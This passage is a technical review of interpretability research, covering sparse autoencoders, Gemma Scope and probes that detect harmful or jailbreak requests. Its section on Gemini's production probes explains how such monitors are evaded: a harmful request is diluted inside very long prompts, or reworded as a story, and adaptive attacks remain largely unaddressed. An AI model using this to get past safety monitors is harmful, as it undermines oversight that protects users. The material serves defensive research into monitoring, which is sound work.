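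A component can also influence the answer indirectly, through later components. To measure direct and indirect effects together, the researchers used activation patching. Suppose the correct answer is B for one question and D for another. They save a component's activation while the model runs on the first question, then insert it while the model runs on the second. If the score for B rises, that component carries information about which letter is correct. When they patched all 45 components at once, the model recovered most of its usual accuracy, scored against the correct answers to the questions that supplied the activations. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because changing the components' activations changed the answer.

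The most interesting of the 45 heads were what Lieberum and colleagues call "correct letter" heads. At the end of the prompt, these heads attend mostly to the correct one of the four labels and raise the score for that letter. They rely on other heads that collect information from the text of the correct answer. Some of the remaining heads mostly favoured one particular letter whatever the answer was, and others spread their attention evenly over all four. The model's general ability to answer these questions therefore came from a mixture of components, many of which could not have solved the task alone.

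It was harder to work out what information the correct letter heads were using. An attention head compares a list of numbers called a query, computed here at the end of the prompt, with another list, called a key, at each label. The better the match, the more weight the label gets. The researchers found that they could compress the varying part of the queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads less effective. They guessed that these dimensions represented position in a list, so that the query meant something like "find the second item".

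To test this, they changed the prompts. Removing the introductory sentence or changing the punctuation between the answers made little difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance they were trying to explain. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly and the correct letter heads seemed not to help at all. The heads apparently use a mixture of an item's position and its letter.

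The researchers summarised the heads' behaviour in six lines of pseudocode, but warned that names in it such as "item numbers" were only approximately right. The code would not reliably predict how the heads would handle an unusual set of labels such as 1, 2, C and D. This is a serious problem for the safety argument, which needs explanations that hold in untested situations.

The two components with the largest direct contributions also had much smaller total effects, which Lieberum and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain. Later components may compensate when a researcher alters an earlier one, so patching can mislead researchers about how the unaltered model works. The study covered only the last part of the circuit and did not explain how Chinchilla determines the answer. Lieberum and colleagues called for more automation because so much of the work was manual. They had shown that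 researchers could locate the important components of a large model, but working out what those components represented was much harder.

### Superposition

Many of a network's neurons, the individual numbers in some of its activations, respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to find out what the network represents by examining them individually. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because a network represents more features than an activation has numbers, by giving each feature its own direction and allowing the directions to overlap.

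Suppose a layer computes only two numbers but has to represent three properties. It can use the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. A later layer can then read each property like a linear probe whose weights are that property's direction. If only the first property is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the correct one is positive. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none are present.

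Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) illustrates why this condition plausibly holds for language. A model will use the concept of relativity to answer a question about Einstein and the concept of eggs to write about omelettes, but it will seldom need both at once.

Probes and CAVs cannot help with features nobody has thought of, and superposition means that there could be far more of these than there are neurons to inspect. (It may not be to blame for the untidy results in Chinchilla, since Lieberum and colleagues expected little superposition on such a narrow set of questions.)

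### How a sparse autoencoder works

In early 2024 the mechanistic team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and doing more basic research on them. An SAE is a separate, much simpler network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It learns this dictionary without anyone specifying the directions in advance. The team calls each dictionary entry a *latent*, to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the features that the model itself may use.

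An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activation x into a longer list f, which gives the strength of each latent. The decoder then uses f to produce x̂, an approximation of the original activation:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, so the decoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its latent and adds up the results. The function σ sets many of the strengths to zero, and its inputs are called the *pre-activations*. Early SAEs used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

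Training adjusts the weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) give the usual formula:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and its approximation. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the latents. The number λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy.

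The three directions from the earlier example can serve as a tiny dictionary. If the encoder uses the same directions and all the constants are zero, the activation (0.9, 0.1) gives pre-activations of about 0.9, −0.36 and −0.54. ReLU leaves only the first, so the decoder produces (0.9, 0), and one latent captures nearly all of the activation. The reconstruction error is 0.1², or 0.01. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.09 and the total loss is 0.10.

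The case for SAEs does not depend on superposition being the right theory. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that an accurate, sparse and readable breakdown would be useful even if the model represented some information in other ways. For the same reason, a successful reconstruction does not prove that the dictionary matches the model's own features.

### Separating presence from strength

The L1 penalty is meant to keep the number of active latents low, but it also penalises each active latent for being strong. Suppose that an SAE has one latent, the correct strength is 1 and λ is 1. If the latent has strength s, the loss is (1 − s)² + s. The loss is 1 at the correct strength, but it reaches its minimum of 0.75 at a strength of 0.5. Training therefore pushes the latent towards half its correct strength. Researchers call this underestimation *shrinkage*. Scaling the strengths back up afterwards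 does not fully solve the problem, because the penalty may also have led the SAE to learn worse directions.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues' solution was the Gated SAE. One part of its encoder, the gate, determines which latents are active, and another estimates how strong they are. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate. The two parts share most of their weights, so a Gated SAE is hardly larger than a standard one. The gate's output jumps straight from off to on, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The researchers therefore applied the penalty to the gate's positive pre-activations and added a second reconstruction term to ensure that the gate selected useful latents.

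The researchers tested Gated SAEs on three language models with up to seven billion parameters. Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents as standard SAEs to reconstruct activations about as well. Because a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation to train, the researchers gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. A small double-blind study found the latents of both kinds similarly interpretable but could not determine which were more so.

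In *Jumping Ahead*, published three months later, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) replaced the gate with a simpler device, the JumpReLU function, which has a threshold for each latent. It sets pre-activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The table shows the effect of three rules on pre-activations of 0.3 and 0.9, assuming the 0.3 is only noise.

| Pre-activation | ReLU | ReLU after subtracting 0.5 | JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 |
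|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary ReLU lets the noise through. Subtracting 0.5 before applying ReLU removes the noise but also weakens the real signal. JumpReLU outputs 0 and 0.9, so only one latent is active and it keeps its full strength.

JumpReLU SAEs also replace the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, which counts the active latents. In the example, the penalty is λ × 1, and it would be the same if the active latent had strength 9 instead of 0.9. The penalty therefore doesn't push the strengths of active latents down.

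The difficulty is training the threshold. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.51 changes nothing for pre-activations of 0.3 and 0.9, so these examples give no hint about which way to move it. Over a very large number of activations, though, a few pre-activations will fall close to the threshold, and the average loss does change smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that its slope is

(R − λ) × p

where p measures how densely the pre-activations cluster at the threshold. R is roughly the reconstruction error that the SAE would add, on average, by switching off a latent that is just at the threshold. Switching it off also saves a penalty of λ. If R is smaller than λ, the latent is not worth its cost and the threshold should rise. If R is larger, the threshold should fall. In practice, the training procedure estimates this slope from the pre-activations that land in a narrow window around the threshold.

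On Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion parameters, JumpReLU SAEs consistently reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs with the same number of active latents. They were also at least as accurate as TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation. JumpReLU SAEs took less computation to train than either, and people rated randomly chosen latents from all three as similarly interpretable. However, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents than Gated SAEs that were active on over 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. Such latents made up less than 0.06% of a JumpReLU SAE with 131,000 latents.

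### Gemma Scope

Training SAEs is expensive, and by 2024 most work on larger models had covered only one layer. Some of the most ambitious studies also used models that outside researchers could not examine. Google DeepMind announced a free set of JumpReLU SAEs on 31 July 2024 and described it the next month in *Gemma Scope*, by Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024). The released SAEs cover every layer of the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter version.

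The team trained SAEs at three sites in each layer of the two smaller models: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the residual stream after both. The models have 26 and 42 layers, which makes 204 sites, and most of the release consists of SAEs of two sizes at each site. There are more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, although many latents probably overlap. Counting versions with different levels of sparsity, the team released more than 2,000 SAEs. They range in size from about 16,000 latents to about a million.

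Each SAE trained on activations from 4 billion to 16 billion tokens of text. The project took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, which Google DeepMind compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. Saving them was far cheaper than rerunning the models for every new SAE.

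Lieberum and colleagues covered every layer to make circuit analysis possible. A researcher with SAEs for only one layer can see which latents are active there, but not how earlier latents produced them or what they affect later. The team hoped a complete set would help outsiders study how larger models reason step by step, learn from examples in a prompt or respond to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training).

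Researchers interpret a latent by looking for a pattern in the text where it is active. One latent was active on words in phrases such as "hot cakes" and "hit the nail on the head", so it apparently represents idioms. A language model can also write an explanation of a latent. To check the explanation, researchers have a model use it to predict the latent's activation on each token, then compare the predictions with the real values.

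Neuronpedia, an independent website for exploring model internals, built an interactive demonstration of Gemma Scope, and the training programme ARENA used the SAEs in its teaching material. The team later said it was encouraged by the quality of the open research the release made possible. Lieberum and colleagues had also invited critics to test the tool, and their list of open problems included whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts and whether they improve performance on practical tasks compared with fair alternatives.

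### What the scores measure

Lieberum and colleagues judged the SAEs mainly on sparsity and accuracy. They measured sparsity with L0, the average number of active latents per token, and accuracy in two ways. The *fraction of variance unexplained* is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. The *delta loss* is the increase in the language model's prediction error when researchers replace its real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so it gives more weight to errors that do more to worsen the model's predictions.

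The Gated SAE study had reported a related score, *loss recovered*, which compares the prediction error added by using the SAE's reconstruction with the error added by setting the whole activation to zero. Suppose a model's error is normally 2, rises to 2.4 with the reconstruction and reaches 10 with zeros. The SAE has then recovered 1 − 0.4/8, or 95%, of the loss. Despite this high score, the increase from 2 to 2.4 could make the model much worse. Delta loss is the increase itself, which is 0.4 in this example.

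Gemma Scope's SAEs left a similar fraction of variance unexplained at all three sites, but their delta loss was higher for the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because everything later in the model depends on the residual stream. A single attention or MLP output is only a small part of that stream, so even a fairly large error in it may do little harm. The SAEs did best on mathematical exercises, which are very formulaic, and worst on parliamentary proceedings in many European languages. They had been trained mostly on English text.

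Larger SAEs gave more accurate reconstructions at the same sparsity, but they did not always capture more kinds of feature. In *feature splitting*, one latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. The sparsity penalty may encourage this, because using a single latent for a common combination of properties incurs a smaller penalty than using a separate latent for each property.

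Sparsity and accuracy don't show whether the latents match anything real in the model. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls reconstruction error and prediction loss proxy metrics, and argues that improving them means little unless performance on a useful task also improves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* supports this with a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four SAE designs tested explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the true features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in important ways, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct data fairly well without finding most of its true features.

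### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025 the team released a much larger suite for Gemma 3, the next generation of the open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of models with 270 million, one billion, four billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, covering both the basic version of each model and the version trained to follow instructions. For the instruction-following versions, the team further trained the basic models' SAEs on real user prompts and the model's responses. According to figures from Google DeepMind reported in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, the project involved training more than a trillion parameters and storing about 110 petabytes of data. That is roughly five times as much data as for the first release.

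The main addition is a full set of *transcoders*. An SAE reconstructs an activation at one point in the model, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace a step of the computation. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on another is linear, so they can calculate how much each latent contributed to later ones. Some transcoders also have a direct linear path from input to output, which handles the simplest part of the MLP's computation and leaves the latents to represent the rest.

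Some features may be spread over several layers, and tools trained on one layer at a time can miss them. The team therefore also trained *crosscoders* for every model, to find latents shared by four layers. For the two smallest sizes, it trained *cross-layer transcoders*, which cover the MLPs in all layers together. McDougall and colleagues used these to draw attribution graphs, diagrams of the latents that led to a particular output. The graphs were generally simpler than those from ordinary transcoders, with fewer latents accounting for the same share of the influence. The team's example is for a single short prompt on the one-billion-parameter model.

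The team also tried to fix some known faults. A new penalty on latents that are active too often eliminated those active on more than 10% of tokens. The SAEs also used Matryoshka training, in which the first part of the dictionary has to give a reasonable reconstruction without the rest. This encourages the SAE to keep general latents alongside specialised ones and reduces *feature absorption*, where a latent for a general property stops responding in cases that a more specific latent already covers.

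By then the team had cut back its SAE research after SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who announced that decision earlier in 2025, suspected that researchers had invested too much in SAEs and doubted that transcoders and crosscoders would transform the field either. The team still went on to release a larger collection of the same tools. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team had given basic SAE research a lower priority but hoped the tools would be useful to others.

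In their revised list of open problems, McDougall and colleagues were less interested in inventing new kinds of SAE, but still wanted people to use existing ones to analyse large circuits and find the causes of strange behaviour. Smith and colleagues had also thought SAEs were worth keeping for exploratory debugging, and had used them to find misleading patterns in their own training data.

This position is consistent. A laboratory can stop trying to improve a tool and still supply it to people who find it useful, especially when most of the expense is in training, which is done only once. Researchers can also use an SAE to find things to investigate even if its dictionary is incomplete, provided they check what they find in some other way. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues similarly argue that SAEs may work poorly for acting on known concepts but work especially well for discovering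 unknown ones. The team did not, however, argue that the likely discoveries justified a release of this size. Smith and colleagues had themselves suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality.

One outside study shows why such exploratory work is appealing and why it needs care. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026), an independent researcher, used Gemma Scope 2 to study how further training changes a model internally. Chopra trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B on different tasks, including mathematics and refusing harmful requests, and compared their activations with the original model's. The raw activations hardly seemed to change. After training on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, their cosine similarity at a late layer was still 0.96. But when Chopra passed the same activations through an SAE with 262,000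 latents, the similarity between the two lists of latents was only 0.56.

Chopra then looked up descriptions of the affected latents on Neuronpedia and had a language model sort them into categories. Some had no obvious connection with the task, which suggests that the training may have had wider effects than intended. Chopra interprets the drop in similarity as a real change in what the model represents, because the SAE stayed fixed. Part of the drop could also come from the thresholds. If a latent's threshold is 0.5, it turns off completely when its pre-activation falls from 0.51 to 0.49, even though the model's own activation has barely changed.

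## Are discovered features better than directions trained from labelled examples?

Concept activation vectors (CAVs), linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) all produce directions in a network's activations. Researchers name the concept before they train a CAV or a linear probe, but an SAE learns without labels and researchers try to name its latents afterwards.

| | CAV | Linear probe | SAE latent |
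|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Examples of a named concept, and other examples | Examples with and without a named property | A large collection of activations |
| What training aims for | Separating the two sets | Separating the two sets | Rebuilding activations from a few latents |
| Usual purpose | Estimating how the concept affects a prediction | Detecting the property in new inputs | Finding properties nobody specified |

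A CAV and a linear probe can be the same vector, since both come from a linear classifier. TCAV then combines that vector with the network's gradient, while using a probe as a detector requires only its score.

The mechanistic team thought that learning without labels might help even for concepts people can already name. If an SAE's latents were close to the features the model uses, a detector built from a few of them could hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. Smith and colleagues reported a test of this idea in March 2025.

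### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to detect harmful user requests, including those that contained a jailbreak. A request counted as harmful even if the jailbreak made the model comply. The researchers used the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 9B and took activations from the residual stream at layer 20, where probes performed most reliably.

For training, they combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. To make both harder to classify, they added jailbreaks, mostly role-play scenarios, to harmful requests and placed harmful text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in it. This produced 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. A further 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) examples came from different collections and included two jailbreaks and two innocent tasks that the probes had not been trained on.

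The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An ordinary linear probe, which they call dense because it can use every number in the activation, scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets. On the OOD set it scored just over 0.999, which means it ranked about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order.

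The SAE probes also needed labelled examples, to select the relevant latents and weight them. The experiment therefore compared classifiers trained with labels on two kinds of input, raw activations and SAE latents.

Probes on the single best latent did much worse than the dense probe and could not fit the training set. Probes on two to 50 latents did better. Five latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data and classify new examples of the same kind nearly perfectly. On the out-of-distribution set, though, these probes were distinctly worse than the dense probe.

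The team suspected that its SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on ordinary text instead of conversations. It tried both training new SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuning the existing Gemma Scope SAEs. Both methods helped by about the same amount, but fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe.

They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, to check whether the SAE was losing relevant information. The table shows how much worse these probes performed than probes trained on the original activations.

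| SAE | Training set | Test set | OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A small reconstruction error can matter a great deal if it affects the part of the activation that a probe uses. Suppose an SAE turns the activation (0.9, 0.1) into (0.9, 0). It has kept nearly everything, but a probe that relies on the second number now receives 0 instead of 0.1. If the losses in the table are differences in AUROC, the probe on the fine-tuned SAE's reconstructions scored about 0.96 on the OOD set, which means it would rank about one in 25 pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order.

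The dense probe did so well that the test could hardly have shown SAE probes to be better. It could have shown them to be nearly as good, which the researchers would have found encouraging. Instead, it showed that the activations contained a direction that worked on unfamiliar jailbreaks, and that the SAE probes failed to recover it fully.

### Why the team had expected the opposite

Smith and colleagues distinguish the real signal from two kinds of misleading pattern that a probe can learn. Noise appears only in the training examples, and enough data usually removes it. A spurious correlation holds throughout the original data but fails elsewhere. In an early version of the experiment, for example, only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could do well by detecting question marks.

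The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts such as danger and violence, and that the SAE would have a latent or a small cluster of latents for each. A sparse probe, limited to a few latents, would then have to use these concepts. A dense probe, which can put a little weight on every number in the activation, could pick up many subtle spurious correlations. The team therefore expected the dense probe to do better on familiar data and the sparse probe on unfamiliar data.

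The researchers offered four explanations for why this did not happen:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect SAE would not help.
- It may be such a combination, but the SAE had learned the component concepts in a distorted form.
- The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions altogether.
- The SAE may represent spurious correlations just as neatly as the real signal, in which case a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the signal.

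Better training might fix a distorted or incomplete dictionary. If harmful intent is not one of the model's own units, the problem is more basic, because people want to detect it anyway. In that case, harmful intent might just be a vague category that depends on who does the labelling, but then it is surprising that the linear probe worked so well on new data. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true and came to doubt that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task.

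A reader in the same online discussion as Marks suggested a version of the first explanation that the concept group might recognise. The model may have its own concept that is close to harmful intent but differs from it in some cases. An SAE that found the model's version would score lower on a test based on human labels, even though that version might better predict what the model will do. The reader proposed a fairer test, in which the probes would predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to refuse. The March experiment cannot settle this, because its labels recorded what the request meant to people.

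### A wider comparison

One task on one model could easily be unrepresentative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader comparison, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks that ranged from recognising basketball players' names to judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs, and the researchers repeated the central ones on a Llama model with different SAEs. The lead researchers were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the study is not independent of the mechanistic team, because Nanda was the senior author and Rajamanoharan was an adviser.

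Kantamneni and colleagues picked whichever of five standard methods did best on validation data and applied it to the test data. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the set of methods improved the test results. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach. Comparing the best of many SAE probes with a single ordinary probe would have favoured SAEs, because some SAE probes would do well by luck.

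With plenty of balanced data, the person would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result would have been slightly worse. The researchers had expected little benefit here, but hoped SAEs would help when a dense probe had less information to learn from. So they reduced the training data to as few as two examples and made one class much rarer than the other, but neither change gave SAEs an average advantage. They also corrupted up to half of the labels. This made the validation data unreliable too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with ordinary logistic regression, and the SAE probe again failed to help.

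Finally, they changed the kind of input on eight tasks. In one, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in French translations. The most relevant latent had an automatically generated description that mentioned living rooms, and it scored 0.99 on the English test but 0.64 on the French one. When the researchers tried translations of the phrase in 15 languages, the latent was most active on English and inactive on French. Its meaning was narrower than its description suggested, which the English test could not have shown.

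An earlier Anthropic study found that SAE probes were slightly better than probes on raw activations at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues think this may be because the comparison was weak. The Anthropic researchers took the highest value of each latent over the whole prompt, which suits latents, but did the same for each number in the raw activation, which works badly. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest value of each latent, SAE probes beat last-token methods on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also let the ordinary probes learn which tokens to attend to.

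They also tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers had been judging new designs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations, and this result raises doubts about that measure.

### Finding flaws in the data

SAEs did unexpectedly help the March team notice the question-mark problem, because one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The researchers cleaned up this and other formatting differences before the final experiment, so the SAE also helped the dense probe it was compared with. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, except by reading through the data.

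Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience on a task about telling human-written from AI-written text. A latent that responded mostly to punctuation led them to discover that the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. But they could have found this without an SAE, because an ordinary probe was also most active on punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

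In one case, the activations of a latent for ungrammatical text seemed not to match the labels in CoLA, an established collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the mismatched sentences did look ungrammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the models' majority verdict differed from the original label for 25% of them. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single latent did better than a probe with 128 latents, which did considerably better than ordinary logistic regression.

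All three classifiers had about the same accuracy over the whole set of corrected labels, so this result does not show that the latent is better at judging grammar. If the latent did better where the original labels were wrong, it must have done worse where they were right. A feature learned without labels can still help check them, because it was not trained to reproduce the labellers' mistakes, but ordinary logistic regression also picked out many of the suspect sentences.

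A probe can reveal only the strongest pattern that separates two sets of examples, whereas an SAE can show several at once. Websites such as Neuronpedia also make latents quick to look up. SAEs are therefore useful for exploring data, provided that somebody checks the findings. The latent that best predicted whether text was about Italy had been automatically described as relating to researchers' names.

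### The decision to cut back, and Marks's objection

Smith and colleagues said their own experiment alone would not have changed the team's plans. Other researchers had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing dangerous knowledge from models and at steering their behaviour. SAEs' successes often involved narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. SAEs also had known faults, including latents that failed to respond to some examples of what they supposedly represented. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, finding useful tasks on which they outperformed other methods should not be so hard. It therefore gave basic SAE research a lower priority and planned to study how training changes models, how models reason at length, and models deliberately trained to deceive.

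Marks objected that the probing experiments did not test whether SAEs break activations down correctly. Even with a perfect dictionary of understandable latents, a sparse probe might generalise no better than a dense one. Marks thought the experiments instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they do not, that is a problem for interpretability more broadly, not for SAEs in particular.

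The team replied that a tool justified by its usefulness should help with a task as important as detecting harmful intent. The team would have accepted results slightly below the linear probe's, but the clear gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because the model lacks them or because the SAEs were poor. The team said its members disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

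Marks is right that a good dictionary could fail this test, so failing it does not show that the dictionary is bad. The results from probes on reconstructions are harder to dismiss, because they show that the SAE discarded some of the information that mattered. The team did not need to prove that SAEs had failed at what they were designed to do to decide that its time was better spent on other work.

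Marks would rather test whether people can use their understanding of the latents. Marks and colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had come to rely on gender. They reduced the bias by switching off latents related to gender, without using data that separated gender from profession. Training a gender probe would require such data. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks still thinks the approach could matter when suitable data are impossible to collect. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

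Kantamneni and colleagues ran a test similar to Marks's on three of the tasks with changed inputs. They asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance, based on the latents' descriptions, and removed the least relevant. On two tasks, going from eight latents to one raised the score by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the change of inputs had lowered it. Removing irrelevant latents does not help when the relevant one has the wrong scope, as the "living room" example shows.

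### Probes in Gemini

The strong results for linear probes suggested using them to check requests to Gemini. Checking every request with a second language model could double the cost. A probe costs almost nothing to run because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) described how they developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in the public versions of Gemini.

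The simple linear probe that had done so well in 2025 was not good enough, because it scores each token and averages the scores, which fails when a harmful request is buried in a very long prompt. Suppose a request has 100 tokens that each score 2, and an attacker adds 900,000 tokens of harmless code that each score −1. The average falls from 2 to almost exactly −1.

Taking the highest score instead creates the opposite problem. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt with 900,000 tokens would have about a 60% chance of setting off a false alarm. As a compromise, the researchers selected a probe that passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average.

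The table compares it with three simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to classify the requests. The rewritten attacks were worked into a story by another Gemini model. The overall error also includes other kinds of data, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic is weighted ten times as heavily as a missed attack because real attacks are rare.

| Classifier | Missed attacks in long prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Missed rewritten attacks | Overall error |
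|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

None of the probes was trained on long prompts. An attention probe that was trained on them had an overall error of 2.38%, but it cost 22 times as much to train. One version of Kramár and colleagues' probe had an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results contradict their claim that this version outperformed every language model they tested.

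The main argument for the probes is their cost, which was more than 10,000 times lower than a language model's. A probe can also work with a language model by clearing requests with very low scores, flagging those with very high scores, and passing the uncertain ones to the model. When the selected probe passed 8% of requests to Flash, the overall error was lower than for either alone, although the uncertainty was large. However, the selected probe missed more than two fifths of the rewritten attacks, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

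Monitors of this kind may become more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gives this as one reason the company's interpretability research is shifting towards immediate safety uses. His *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) lists monitoring a model's activations directly among the methods that need to improve.

### Did the older concept method win?

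The mechanistic team found that linear classifiers trained on labelled examples were better than its own SAEs at detection. TCAV, the concept group's best-known method, also starts with labelled examples and a linear classifier, but it is meant to explain predictions. Nobody in these studies used a CAV to find out why Gemma or Gemini gave an answer, so the results don't show that the concept group had the better approach.

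Marks argues that a probe used only as a classifier, with no further use of its direction, should count as a method from outside interpretability. The selected Gemini probe has no single direction to interpret, because it includes a small neural network. It can flag a request as a likely cyberattack, but it does not show how Gemini recognises one or how Gemini will respond.

A linear probe can be highly accurate even when its direction differs from the one in which the concept changes the activation. Suppose that stripes add s to the first of two numbers in an activation, while an unrelated property, such as brightness, adds n to both. The activation is then (s + n, n). Stripes change it along (1, 0), but the ideal probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the brightness and leaves s.

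Suppose that the network's score for some class depends only on the second number. Adding stripes then has no effect on the score, but the gradient is (0, 1), and multiplying it by the probe's direction gives −1. Every directional derivative is negative, so the TCAV score is 0, which suggests that stripes consistently count against the class. Repeating the training with different random pictures would not expose the mistake if brightness varied the same way in all of them. A probe can therefore detect a concept perfectly and still give a false explanation, which may be one reason why Ramaswamy and colleagues found pairs of accurate CAVs for the same concept pointing in almost unrelated directions.

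In this example, subtracting the average activation without stripes from the average with stripes would give the correct direction, provided that average brightness was the same in both sets. Another participant in the discussion with Marks reported that such differences between averages had worked much better than linear probes for changing a model's behaviour. Hewitt, who led the concept group's research on new words, disagrees that these differences are especially good, and writes in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that steering vectors trained directly to change behaviour work better.

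Hewitt also questions whether any direction can safely be treated as representing a concept. In one experiment, a single direction steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly Hewitt applied it. In another, two directions each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. If a direction simply represented a concept, applying it more strongly should give more of that concept, and adding two directions should combine their concepts.

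Hewitt created these directions deliberately, so the experiments do not show that ordinary CAVs or SAE latents behave this way. Hewitt answers that nobody has given a good reason to consider directions from SAEs or averages more natural. The warning applies equally to labelled and discovered directions, as does one from Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025). In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they point out that both probing and SAEs can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

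### Were dictionaries necessary?

Researchers adopted SAEs because neurons that respond to several unrelated things seemed impossible to interpret. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study published late that year, challenges this reasoning. It also addresses two other objections to interpreting neurons: that representations seem to change from layer to layer, and that a single fact seems to be spread over many neurons.

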